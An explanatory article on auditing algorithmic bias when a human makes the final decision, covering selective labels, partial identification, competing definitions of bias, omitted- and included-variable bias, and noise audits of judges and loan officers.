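# Auditing algorithmic bias when a human makes the final decision

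## Why people with the same record get different decisions

An audit for algorithmic bias checks whether a decision system treats people worse because of their race, sex or other group membership. The simplest audits examine software that decides by itself. But in many courts, banks and welfare offices, the software only produces a risk score or a recommendation, and a judge, loan officer or caseworker makes the decision. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) notes that judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode risk assessments that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, so an auditor who tested only the assessments would have learned little about who went to jail.

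A lender's model may recommend approval for two applicants with identical files, including the same income, credit history and score. The loan officer may then interview both, approve one and turn the other down. Someone who reads the files afterwards cannot explain the difference. One applicant may have convincingly explained a gap in employment, or the officer may have been tired when the other came in, or disliked an accent.

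### Randomness relative to a record

The following notation distinguishes these possibilities. X is the recorded features, meaning everything about a case that the auditor can see, including the algorithm's score or recommendation. G is the person's group. U is the unrecorded considerations, meaning whatever the human weighs that is missing from the record, whether or not it bears on the outcome. D is the decision, with D = 1 for the favourable one (approve, release, call back). Y is the outcome that the decision-maker tries to predict, defined as what would happen if the person got the favourable decision, with Y = 1 for a bad result such as default. A rejected applicant therefore has a Y too, although nobody can observe it. Noise is variation in decisions that reflects neither the facts of the case nor the person's group.

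The quantity that most audits start from is the decision probability,

Pr(D = 1 | X, G),

which is the share of cases with the same recorded features and group that get the favourable decision. If 100 applicants from one group have the same file and the officer approves 60 of them, the decision probability for that file and group is 0.6.

Nobody need have tossed a coin to produce that 0.6. Suppose the officer approves everyone who can explain the employment gap and rejects everyone who cannot, and 60 of the 100 can. To a person sitting in the room, the decisions follow a rule without exceptions. To an auditor with only the files, they look like a lottery with a 60% chance of winning. Add a line about the explanation to each file and the lottery disappears, because every decision probability becomes 0 or 1. In symbols, the decision probability is an average over whatever the file leaves out:

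Pr(D = 1 | X, G) = Σ Pr(D = 1 | X, G, U = u) × Pr(U = u | X, G), summed over the values u.

Among people with the same file, the officer may respond differently to the same explanation depending on the person's group, or good explanations may be more common in one group than in the other. The auditor observes only the combined effect of these two factors.

### What fills the gap

Some of the leftover variation can reflect information about the outcome. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score for these patients uses nine characteristics. It omits the use of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which doctors can ask about. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine characteristics and calculated how swapping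 the two decisions in each pair would change the number of mistakes. Among 1,000 pairs, swapping would have added a mistake in 42 and removed one in 2. If the doctors had varied their decisions for no reason, those two numbers should have been about equal. So some of the variation that the nine characteristics could not explain came from what the doctors knew about their patients. This knowledge did not make the doctors better predictors than the score overall. The doctors caught 99% of the serious cases and were correct for about 55% of all patients, while a cut-off on the score caught 98% and was correct for about 60%.

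Other legitimate aims can also affect a decision, even though they carry no information about Y. For example, a judge may release only one of two equally risky defendants because that defendant would lose a job if jailed. Whether such an aim is legitimate is a question of law and policy that data cannot settle. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) take bail judges' only legal objective to be releasing most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct low. On that reading, protecting jobs is not part of the judge's task, so if steady jobs are more common in one group, the resulting gap in release rates counts as discrimination. An auditor who accepts protecting jobs as a legitimate aim would consider the same releases proper.

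Decisions can also differ because of inconsistency, which is noise in the sense above. Two officers may differ in strictness, or one officer may differ from morning to afternoon. Alur and colleagues cite a study by Eren and Mocan in which Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Such noise is unfair to people who happen to get a harsher decision, but if it affects groups equally, it creates no average gap between them. Measuring it usually requires more than one judgement on the same case.

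Bias can also be part of the variation in decisions that the record doesn't explain. Some of it appears as a difference between two groups' decision probabilities, but bias that varies within a group is hard to distinguish from noise. For example, an officer might mark down only those applicants who have a strong accent. In *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, Daniel Chen points out that in statistical models of judges, their psychological, political, economic and moral biases may all end up in the error term, along with everything else the statistician cannot observe.

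Case records may not show whether different decisions reflect chance, extra information or error. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict from mug shots alone whether judges would jail defendants. The face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in jailing. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants the model rated most likely to be jailed and the quarter it rated least likely, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Age, sex, race and skin colour did not account for the link between faces and detention. Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. In a file without a photograph, these differences would look like chance. Appearance could in principle be useful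 information, if well-groomed people turn up for trial more reliably, but Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that its influence is mostly judicial error.

### Rules that can be rerun, decisions that happen once

With a fixed scoring rule, much of this difficulty goes away. The same input gives the same output, so an auditor can enter a file, change one item, and read off the new score. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, build on this an argument that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove, provided that regulation forces firms to keep the model and its training data. A hiring manager cannot answer the equivalent question about a candidate of another race even in good faith, because people often do not know why they chose as they did. (A language model whose answers vary from run to run falls in between: an auditor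 can at least run it many times.)

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, draws the contrast using backtesting, which means applying a system to cases that someone has already decided. A lender can run this year's model on last year's applications, but nobody can find out how an officer who decided an application with the model's advice would have decided it without that advice.

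When a human and an algorithm work together, the log shows every override, meaning every human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues count this as an advantage over purely human decisions. The advantage is real but limited, because the log doesn't record the reason for an override. The lender's log shows that the officer overrode the model for one of the two applicants, but the entry would be the same whether the cause was information, mercy, a bad mood or prejudice. Auditing the model alone is also not enough, because people can use an unbiased model in biased ways. In experiments on pretrial release and lending, Green and Chen found that participants used a risk assessment in racially biased ways under every form of presentation they tried. Their participants were lay people recruited online, so the result is a reason for concern about judges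 and loan officers but doesn't show how they behave.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

If the officer's rejections were well founded, the rejected applicants should have been worse risks. The lender can't check this directly, because it learns whether someone repays only if the officer approved the loan. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a "label" is a recorded outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medicine has long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, in which estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong because only selected patients go on to the definitive test.

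In the earlier example of 100 identical files, the officer approved 60 applicants, and 6 of them defaulted, a rate of 10%. This is Pr(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the default rate among people the officer approved, which can differ from Pr(Y = 1 | X), the rate among everyone with this file. If the officer chose well, the 40 rejected applicants were more likely to default. If 14 of them would have defaulted, the rate for all 100 would be 20%. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), observe that a model trained on such data also learns the rate among approved applicants.

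The auditor cannot know that 14 of the 40 rejected applicants would have defaulted. It could have been none or all of them, so from the files alone, the auditor can tell only that the default rate among all applicants is between 6% and 46%. A million more files of the same kind would not narrow that range. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value, and partially identified if the data would only narrow it to a range. Here, the default rate among approved applicants is identified, but the rate among all applicants is only partially identified.

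An assumption can narrow the range to a single value. If the officer in effect chose at random among people with identical files, the 60 are a fair sample of the 100 and the answer is 10%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best trade-offs an algorithm can reach between accuracy and fairness. When a judge may know more than the record contains, it gives only ranges, and only for certain measures of error. It reaches single values by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and that every kind of record has some chance of selection. The first assumption is least believable when the human adds the most useful information beyond the record. In Stanford Engineering's *Which is more fair*, Jure Leskovec, one of Lakkaraju's co-authors, gives the example of a judge who notices whether the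 defendant's family has come to court. If family support does predict good conduct, the released defendants are lower risk than their files suggest, and the auditor has no data on that support.

### Three things that "bias" can mean

In the most familiar sense, a decision process is biased if changing only a person's group, and nothing else in the record, changes the chance of a favourable decision. Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters use this definition in *Audits as Evidence* (2019) for experiments that send fictitious job applications to employers. An employer discriminates if its probability of calling back a Black applicant differs from its probability of calling back a white one. Because the definition concerns probabilities rather than single decisions, an employer may discriminate without having wronged any applicant in the study, if it would have called none of them back whatever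 their race. An employer with equal probabilities may also produce a suspicious-looking result by luck. Courts have been uneasy with evidence of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues cite *McCleskey v. Kemp*, in which the US Supreme Court rejected statistics on the death penalty in Georgia and demanded proof of discrimination in the particular case.

Fictitious applications suit this definition because the employer sees only the file, so U cannot differ between the two versions. U can differ between real applicants, so a gap in their decision probabilities at the same X is only grounds for suspicion. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) also reports an objection in principle from the social sciences, that it may be a mistake to treat race or gender as a discrete marker that can be changed while everything else about a person stays the same.

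Bias can also mean applying different standards of risk. The test for this compares Pr(D = 1 | R, G) across groups, where R is the probability of the bad outcome given everything the decision-maker could see, Pr(Y = 1 | X, U, G). The simplest case is a lender who accepts a 20% chance of default from one group but only 10% from another. A rule that never mentions group can also fail the test if it relies on a feature that is more common in one group and only weakly related to risk. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million street stops by New York police, where the decision was whether to frisk the person for weapons (here the act is the unfavourable choice). Among people with similar recorded characteristics, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians 3 to 4 percentage points more often than white ones.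 Among people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points. Much of the difference between these figures comes from entries such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly, so adjusting for them hides the disparity they cause. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their risk estimate is limited because officers see more than the form records, and nobody knows what the people they did not frisk were carrying.

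Arnold and colleagues define bias in a third way, as different treatment of people who would have the same outcome. They compare the release rates of white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, written Pr(D = 1 | Y, G). This measure includes bias that originates outside the courtroom. If police discrimination has lengthened Black defendants' criminal records, a judge who applies a race-neutral rule to those records will release equally risky white and Black defendants at different rates.

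A decision process can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kleinberg and colleagues describe college applications that include letters from racially biased teachers. A model with access to race can learn that a lukewarm letter is weaker evidence against students whom teachers tend to underrate, and correct for it. The model then gives different scores to applicants with identical files in order to apply the same standard to everyone.

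Suppose a lender's files sort applicants into a safer band, where 10% default, and a riskier band, where 40% do, and that the files contain everything the officer knows. The officer approves everyone in the safer band and rejects everyone in the riskier one, regardless of group. Group A has 80 of its 100 applicants in the safer band, and group B has 50 of its 100. Applicants with the same file get the same decision, as do applicants with the same risk. But the officer approves 72 of the 84 people in group A who would have repaid (86%) and only 45 of the 75 in group B (60%). To raise group B's rate to match group A's, the officer would have to approve nearly two-thirds of B's riskier band while still rejecting all of A's, which would be a double standard of risk. The officer would then be lending to 71% of the people in group B who would default, compared with 50% in group A.

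One defense of the officer is that no one can act on an outcome that has not happened yet. But treating equal risks equally does not help the 30 people in group B who would have repaid and got no loan. US disparate impact law, which covers unjustified harm to a protected group whatever the intent, gives this objection some support. But according to Arnold and colleagues, a gap among people with the same potential outcome would probably be necessary to win such a case and might not be sufficient.

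## Theory: how different hidden processes produce the same data

Suppose a lender's records contain 2,000 applicants with identical files, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model recommended approving all of them, but loan officers overrode it and rejected 200 people in group A and 300 in group B. This gap of 10 percentage points is about five times its standard error, so the probability of rejection almost certainly differs between the groups. But the auditor can't tell whether the officers treated group B worse, because very different ways of deciding would produce the same counts.

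### Three processes behind one set of counts

The officers may be relying on bank statements that never enter the record. Perhaps they find a problem in the statements of 20% of group A and 30% of group B. If they reject those applicants and approve everyone else, whatever their group, they approve 800 people in group A and 700 in group B.

The officers may instead apply a double standard. In this version, the bank statements flag 20% of each group, and the officers reject all of those applicants. They approve all 800 remaining applicants in group A but reject one in eight of the 800 remaining in group B, or 100 people, which leaves 700 approvals.

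A third possibility is that officers read group B's files less accurately. Suppose that no document is involved and that every applicant in both groups is good enough to clear the officers' bar by the same margin, m. An officer perceives each applicant's strength with some error, which follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The officer rejects an applicant only when an unfavourable error wipes out the whole margin, so

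Pr(D = 1) = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below the point z standard deviations above its mean. If σ is about 1.19 times the margin, officers approve 80% of applicants on average. If it is about 1.91 times the margin, they approve 70%. Everyone faces the same bar, and errors are as often generous as harsh, but a generous error does nothing for someone who already clears the bar. Economists have long studied unequal accuracy of this kind. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, cite models in which minority workers' outcomes are harder to predict because the signals about them are noisier.

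Any statistical test that uses only these records has the same input in all three cases, so it gives the same result, which cannot be right in all of them. If the officers follow the document, changing an applicant's group would not change any decision. Under the double standard, 100 people in group B lost a loan because of their group. Under unequal misreading, everyone in group B has a 70% chance of approval, while an equally strong applicant in group A has an 80% chance, so group B also loses about 100 loans. The effect of group on approval is zero in the first case and 10 percentage points in the other two, so the records do not identify it.

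A mix of these processes can also produce the same data. If the document flags 25% of group B and officers reject one in 15 of the rest, approvals again total 700. Based on the counts alone, a double standard could account for anywhere from 0 to 300 of group B's rejections.

### When the auditor sees everything the decision-maker saw

More complete records would not settle every question either. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, model an employer who sees a signal of each worker's productivity, such as a test score. The employer combines the score with a belief about the average productivity of the worker's group, and hires if the resulting estimate clears a bar. The score that a worker needs is

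s = u + (τ/η)(u − μ),

where u is the bar, μ is the average that the employer expects from the group, τ measures how tightly the employer thinks productivity clusters around that average, and η is how precise the employer thinks the score is. The auditor sees every score, and finds that the employer hires from group M at 6.25 and above but from group F only at 6.75 and above.

This employer discriminates, since workers with scores between the two groups' requirements get different decisions depending on their group, but the decisions don't show why. With τ = 0.5, η = 2, u = 6 and μ = 5 for group M, the higher requirement for group F could come from a higher bar (6.4), which economists would usually call prejudice, from a belief that group F's average is 3, or from treating group F's scores as a third as precise. Bohren and colleagues show that a continuum of combinations of bar, believed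 average and believed precision fits any observed pair of requirements.

The formula also shows that imprecision can help a group. An employer who knows that a group's scores are unreliable relies more on the group's average. That raises the required score if the average is below the bar and lowers it if the average is above. Arnold and colleagues estimate that risk signals are less precise for Black defendants in New York City, and that this reduces the disparity in bail decisions. The lender's officers in the misreading example do not know that they misread group B's files, so they take each reading at face value, and imprecision harms applicants who clear the bar. If everyone had fallen short of the bar by the same margin, the same errors would have favoured group B, with approval rates of 30% against 20%.

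### What further data could separate the explanations

The table shows what an auditor of the lender would find with more information. Each pair of figures gives group A first and group B second.

| | Missing document | Double standard | Unequal misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals per 1,000 applicants | 800, 700 | 800, 700 | 800, 700 |
| Approval rate among unflagged applicants | 100%, 100% | 100%, 87.5% | No document involved |
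| Cases per 1,000 on which two officers would disagree | 0, 0 | 0, between 0 and 175 | 320, 420 |

The missing document would be the most direct evidence, because it would show whether officers treat unflagged applicants alike. But the auditor has to know it exists, and much of what an officer notices in an interview is never written down.

For repeat readings, a second officer decides each case with the same information but without knowing the first decision. Officers who all follow the document always agree. If they misread files at random and independently, they disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of group A's cases and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of group B's. The double standard is harder to detect this way. If officers turn down unflagged members of group B at random, two of them would disagree on 175 cases. If they all object to the same 100 people, perhaps because of an accent, they would never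 disagree, and the result would look the same as the one the missing document produces. Officers can also share a misreading, for example if none of them understands a foreign qualification.

Data on outcomes would be most useful if it covered the rejected applicants. They should default more often than approved ones if officers relied on a predictive document, but no more often if officers misread their files. Random assignment of cases would show whether some officers have a wider gap between the groups than colleagues with a comparable mix of cases. It could not reveal a double standard that all the officers share, unless the auditor combined it with data on outcomes.

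Asking decision-makers what they believe can separate prejudice from mistaken beliefs. Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment in which people acting as employers saw profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, then stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The employers offered Americans less than they offered Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better (the difference was not statistically significant). An auditor who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have inferred a dislike of Americans. But when asked, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse, and after learning the true averages they changed their offers accordingly. Of 105 empirical articles on discrimination that the team found in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% tested whether beliefs were accurate.

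### Omitted and included variables

If the officers were following the missing document, an auditor who read the 10-point gap as unequal treatment would be making an error called omitted-variable bias. It arises when decisions depend on something that differs between groups and is missing from the data. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the New York police stops, gives the example of loan officers who consider payment history. If payment history is correlated with race and the auditor's data omit it, a comparison of approval rates can suggest discrimination where none exists. Jung and colleagues consider this bias typical, because an auditor can rarely measure everything relevant to a decision, and most of what is missing will be at least weakly related to group.

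The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose the document flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and the officers again turn down one in eight unflagged members of group B. They then approve 700 people in each group, so the approval rates are equal even though the double standard caused 100 rejections.

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) state what must be true for a comparison of similar records to measure unequal treatment. In the lender's case, each applicant has two potential decisions. D(a) is what the officer would decide if they perceived the applicant as a member of group A, and D(b) is the decision if they perceived the same applicant as a member of group B. The effect of group is the average of D(b) − D(a). The auditor sees only one of the two decisions for each applicant, but can still recover the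 average if, among people with the same record, actual group membership is unrelated to D(a) and to D(b). Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability, because it concerns only the subset of people who reached the stage under study. It holds for the double standard and for unequal misreading, where the 10-point gap is the true effect, but not for the missing document, where the true effect is zero.

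Their application is to prosecutors deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. The condition would fail if prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher didn't have, and those statements were available more often for white suspects. Biased arrests do not necessarily violate the condition, because an arrest happens before the prosecutor forms an impression of the suspect's race. But a comparison of charging decisions then measures only the discrimination that prosecutors add, not any discrimination in who was arrested.

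Collecting more variables and adjusting for them can remove omitted-variable bias, but it can also create the opposite problem. Suppose the auditor obtains the missing document and compares applicants with the same flag status. The gap vanishes, since officers approve every unflagged applicant and reject every flagged one. The adjustment has corrected the error if a flag means missed payments and these predict default. But if a flag means an address in a neighbourhood where mostly members of group B live, and the address has no bearing on repayment, the adjustment has hidden the disparity the auditor was looking for. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

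Jung and colleagues quote Ayres on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In that 1971 case, the US Supreme Court held that a company could not impose a high school diploma requirement that had little relation to job performance and excluded many Black workers. A statistician who compared only workers with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, but the lawsuit was about whether the diploma requirement was justified. Adjusting for the wrong variable can also conceal deliberate discrimination. Under redlining, lenders denied mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, so an analysis that adjusted for neighbourhood would find no sign of racial discrimination.

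Arnold and colleagues estimated both biases for bail decisions in New York City. White defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants'. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and omitted-variable bias accounted for the rest. Adjusting for characteristics such as criminal history and type of crime reduced the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points. They interpret this reduction as included-variable bias, because part of the disparity can arise through those characteristics.

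Whether an adjustment is a mistake therefore depends on the definition of bias. An auditor asking whether officers treat identical files alike should adjust for everything in the file, while one asking whether they treat equally risky cases alike should adjust for a feature only as far as it predicts the outcome. Ayres suggested including doubtful variables but capping their weight at a justifiable level, though Jung and colleagues point out that a justifiable cap is hard to find.

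Outsiders also have difficulty knowing which features predict the outcome. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models hiring with a regulator who doesn't know which firms discriminate or which characteristics predict productivity. Allowing firms to use more characteristics improves their predictions, but it also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen people out. If firms use algorithms and must disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator learns which characteristics are predictive, and discrimination in the model falls to zero. This result assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average productivity whatever their group. The equivalent assumption for the lender would fail if its missing document predicted default, because group B has more flags among applicants with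 the same record.

### Why some variation is necessary

Unexplained variation in decisions makes bias hard to measure, but it also provides repayment data on some applicants whose files match those of rejected applicants. If the record fully determined the decision, officers would approve everyone with one kind of file and reject everyone with another. The lender would then have no repayment data for the rejected kind, and could judge those rejections only by extrapolating from people with different files.

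Even when officers approve some people with a given file, the data only partially identify the default rate among everyone with that file, narrowing it to a range, as in the earlier example of 100 applicants. The range is as wide as the share of people the officers rejected, which is 20 percentage points for group A and 30 for group B. It would be 100 points for a group whose applicants the officers always rejected.

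An auditor can learn about outcomes after approval only if Pr(D = 1 | X, G) is above zero for every kind of case under study. Comparing the effects of approval and rejection also requires it to be below one. Statisticians call this overlap, or positivity. Gaebler and colleagues use "overlap" for a different condition, that both groups contain people with the record in question, and an audit may meet one condition but not the other.

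Overlap can fail when experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. A home visit happens only if the call worker asks for one, so if all call workers dismiss a certain kind of report, nobody finds out what a visit would have revealed. They propose learning from the experts' decisions where the experts are consistent, and from observed outcomes elsewhere.

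Usually only one call worker assesses each report, so the researchers have to infer consistency between workers. They train a model to predict the decisions, then check whether a confident prediction rests on the past choices of many workers or only a few. The approach assumes that consistent experts are correct. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga and colleagues say this is often reasonable for knowledgeable experts, but acknowledge that consistency can also come from shared errors or bias, and that the recorded data alone cannot validate the assumption. Auditors therefore have the least evidence of harm when every decision-maker holds the same prejudice.

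### Noisy decisions as accidental experiments

Inconsistent decisions leave more evidence. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, uses this to explain how an algorithm trained on biased decisions can turn out less biased than the people who made them. In the model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two types of candidate to interview. Type 1 passes the interview with probability p₁, and type 0 with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r when a candidate passes, but also gets a private benefit b from choosing type 0, which is the bias. A random shock η, caused by something like the weather or a sports result, sometimes tips the balance. The recruiter chooses type 1 when

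r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b.

Let q be the share of choices that go to type 1. The bias keeps q at or below one half. An engineer then trains an algorithm on the results. In the data, a candidate is a success only if the recruiter chose them and they passed. With enough data, the algorithm predicts success rates of q × p₁ for type 1 and (1 − q) × p₀ for type 0, and it then always picks the type with the higher predicted rate.

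Suppose type 1 passes 60% of the time and type 0 passes 30% of the time. Without noise, the recruiter never chooses type 1, and the algorithm copies this bias exactly. If noise leads the recruiter to choose type 1 in 20% of cases, the predictions are 12% for type 1 and 24% for type 0. The algorithm therefore always picks type 0, and the pass rate falls from the recruiter's 36% to 30%. If the recruiter chooses type 1 in 40% of cases, the predictions become 24% and 18%, so the algorithm always picks type 1 and the pass rate rises from 42% to 60%.

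The switch comes when q exceeds p₀/(p₀ + p₁), which is one third in this example. If type 0 passed only 10% of the time, the threshold would be one seventh, so correcting a more harmful bias takes less noise. The predictions reflect the true ratio between the types only when q is one half. Cowgill concludes that the algorithm's bias disappears completely only if the recruiter was picking at random.

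The threshold exists because, in the engineer's data, people who were never interviewed count as failures. An auditor who knows who was interviewed can avoid this problem by dividing passes by interviews. If the noise is truly random, this gives the correct pass rate for type 1 however rarely the recruiter chose that type, as long as the total number of interviews is large enough.

Cowgill's result depends on the noise being random, meaning unrelated to the outcome and to all other variables, recorded or not. The recruiter in the model also has no private information about candidates' quality. For the lender, this is the earlier assumption that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record. Unequal misreading satisfies it if the errors are unrelated to repayment, but a missing document that predicts default violates it. The counts are the same in both cases, so the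 auditor cannot tell from them whether the officers ran an accidental experiment. Cowgill (2020) makes the same point about the engineer in a later version of the paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. The engineer may not know that the recruiter's hidden reasons are noise, and many combinations of quality, bias and noise could have produced the same data.

The later version also includes a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on its past decisions and let it override human screeners at random. Candidates whom the algorithm chose and the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass a face-to-face interview and get an offer than candidates whom both would have chosen. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had been selected. The gains were largest among candidates whom recruiters had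 been unlikely to select but had judged inconsistently, such as people without referrals or from less prestigious colleges. This fits the theory, although it comes from one job opening in one location. The random overrides are also better evidence than the historical noise, because they were unrelated to candidates' quality by design.

Even truly random noise is informative only about some people. Cowgill and Tucker explain that it changes the decision only in marginal cases, where the decision-maker is close to indifferent. Strong candidates are accepted and weak ones rejected regardless of the noise, so it provides no evidence about what would happen if those decisions were reversed.

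An organisation can also create variation on purpose. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) built a résumé-screening algorithm that gives credit for a candidate's statistical upside, so it sometimes selects people from groups the firm knows little about. Cowgill considers deliberate experiments much more efficient than human moodiness, which varies decisions in the wrong cases as often as in the right ones. Experiments may also become more necessary, because a company that adopts an algorithm to make its decisions consistent removes the accidental variation it could have learned from.

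## How much is inconsistency and how much is information

Suppose the lender's officers approve 60 of every 100 applicants who have a certain file, and a second officer sits in on each interview and decides independently. As with the repeat readings described earlier, the two would never disagree if they always reacted to the same things, and would disagree on 48% of applicants if each decided at random. For results in between, and for officers drawn at random from the same pool,

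share of the variation that is inconsistency = disagreement rate ÷ 2p(1 − p),

where p is the decision probability. If the officers disagreed on 12% of applicants, inconsistency would account for a quarter of the variation. The other three-quarters would come from things that officers tend to react to in the same way, whether or not those things bear on repayment. So the auditor needs to know how often people disagree about the same case, and also whether the part they agree on predicts the outcome.

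### Several people, one case

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial services firm that ran half of this experiment by accident. A customer mistakenly sent the same application file to two of its offices. The offices had the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

In a noise audit, an organisation has people with the same job separately judge the same cases. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference at one insurance company was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. When asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, 828 senior executives gave a median guess of 10%.

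Jason Collins explains on his blog how to calculate such a figure. The auditor divides the gap between two people's judgements by their average, so prices of $200 and $400 differ by about 67%. If one underwriter quotes $10,000, a difference of 55% means that another quotes about $17,600. The auditor doesn't need to know the right price, which makes noise audits much easier to run than tests of accuracy.

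In 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont volunteered for the same kind of test, passing sentence on paper in an experiment run by Partridge and Eldridge (1974), *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*. The main part used 20 real presentence reports that were typical of the courts' work, with names and dates changed. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases when the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case were left out. In one case, sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. More experienced judges agreed with one another no more than newer ones did.

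No real defendant would serve these sentences, so the judges may have taken less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought this mattered little, because the judges disagreed about as much on familiar offences as on unfamiliar ones. On the other hand, they noted that the experiment removed a source of variation that exists in court, where different probation officers write the reports.

The more serious limitation for an auditor trying to separate inconsistency from information is that every judge read the same pages, while a judge in court also sees the defendant. An experiment on paper measures how much judges disagree when they all have the same information, but it doesn't show how much of the variation in real sentences comes from what they learn in the courtroom. The design with a second officer in the interview room would come closer to showing that.

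### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *When noise influences decision making*, an extract from their book *Noise*, argue that better judgement requires overcoming noise as well as bias. The book divides noise into three parts, which *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on language models, summarises in a line each. Level noise means that people differ on average, as when one judge is harsher than another overall. Pattern noise means that people react differently to particular cases. Occasion noise means that the same person would decide the same case differently at another time. For a sentence that judge j gives in case i on occasion t, this amounts to

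sentence = case(i) + level(j) + pattern(i, j) + occasion(i, j, t),

where case(i) is the average sentence that all the judges would give.

A 1979 survey of federal judges gives a rough idea of how much sentences depend on the case and how much on the judge. In the survey, reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers showed judges 16 invented cases, each with seven facts such as the offence, the offender's record and whether there was a guilty plea. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and fine. Among the 208 judges in the analysis, differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time. Differences in the judges' overall severity, which is level noise, accounted for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, mostly judges giving different weight to the same fact. The type of crime alone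 contributed 11.7 of those 34 percentage points, because judges disagreed about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud. Fines were far less predictable. The facts of the case explained 4% of the variance in fines, and the judges' overall tendencies explained 38%.

Partridge and Eldridge similarly found that very few of the judges they studied were consistently severe or lenient. Almost all were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and milder in others. An auditor who has only averages could miss this, because two judges with the same average sentence may disagree about most defendants.

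Neither study measured occasion noise, because no judge sentenced the same case twice. In the survey by Clancy and colleagues, a judge's bad mood on the day of the interview would count as part of the 21%, and any wavering from one case to the next would count as part of the 34%. To isolate occasion noise, an auditor has to give the same person the same case again once they have had time to forget it. Studies such as the one on Louisiana's football losses instead infer it from actual decisions by finding an irrelevant event that shifts them.

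Bias can appear in any of these parts, or in none. A judge who is harsher than their colleagues only towards Black defendants adds to pattern noise. If every judge is harsher towards Black defendants by the same amount, the extra severity becomes part of the case average, and a noise audit, which measures only disagreement, does not detect it. Collins considers it an advantage that noise can be measured without arguing about whether decisions are biased, but for a bias audit this is also the method's main weakness.

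Written rules and machines do not necessarily remove the disagreement. *Not Self-Decidable* notes that psychiatrists adopted explicit diagnostic rules and structured interviews because they so often disagreed. In trials of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, agreement was still weak for many conditions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, six diagnoses scored between 0.20 and 0.39, and three scored lower. In the paper's own experiment, four language models agreed almost perfectly on clear material, but on regulatory text their agreement scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and no model was consistently the most cautious. A firm that used a language model as its second officer would therefore also have to measure the model's noise.

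### When only one judge decides each case

Real courts seldom have two judges decide the same case separately, so most studies of them compare averages. A 2021 report by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that collects court records, compared judges in the same federal courthouse who had sentenced different people. Their median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more in half of the courthouses, and by more than 60 months in five.

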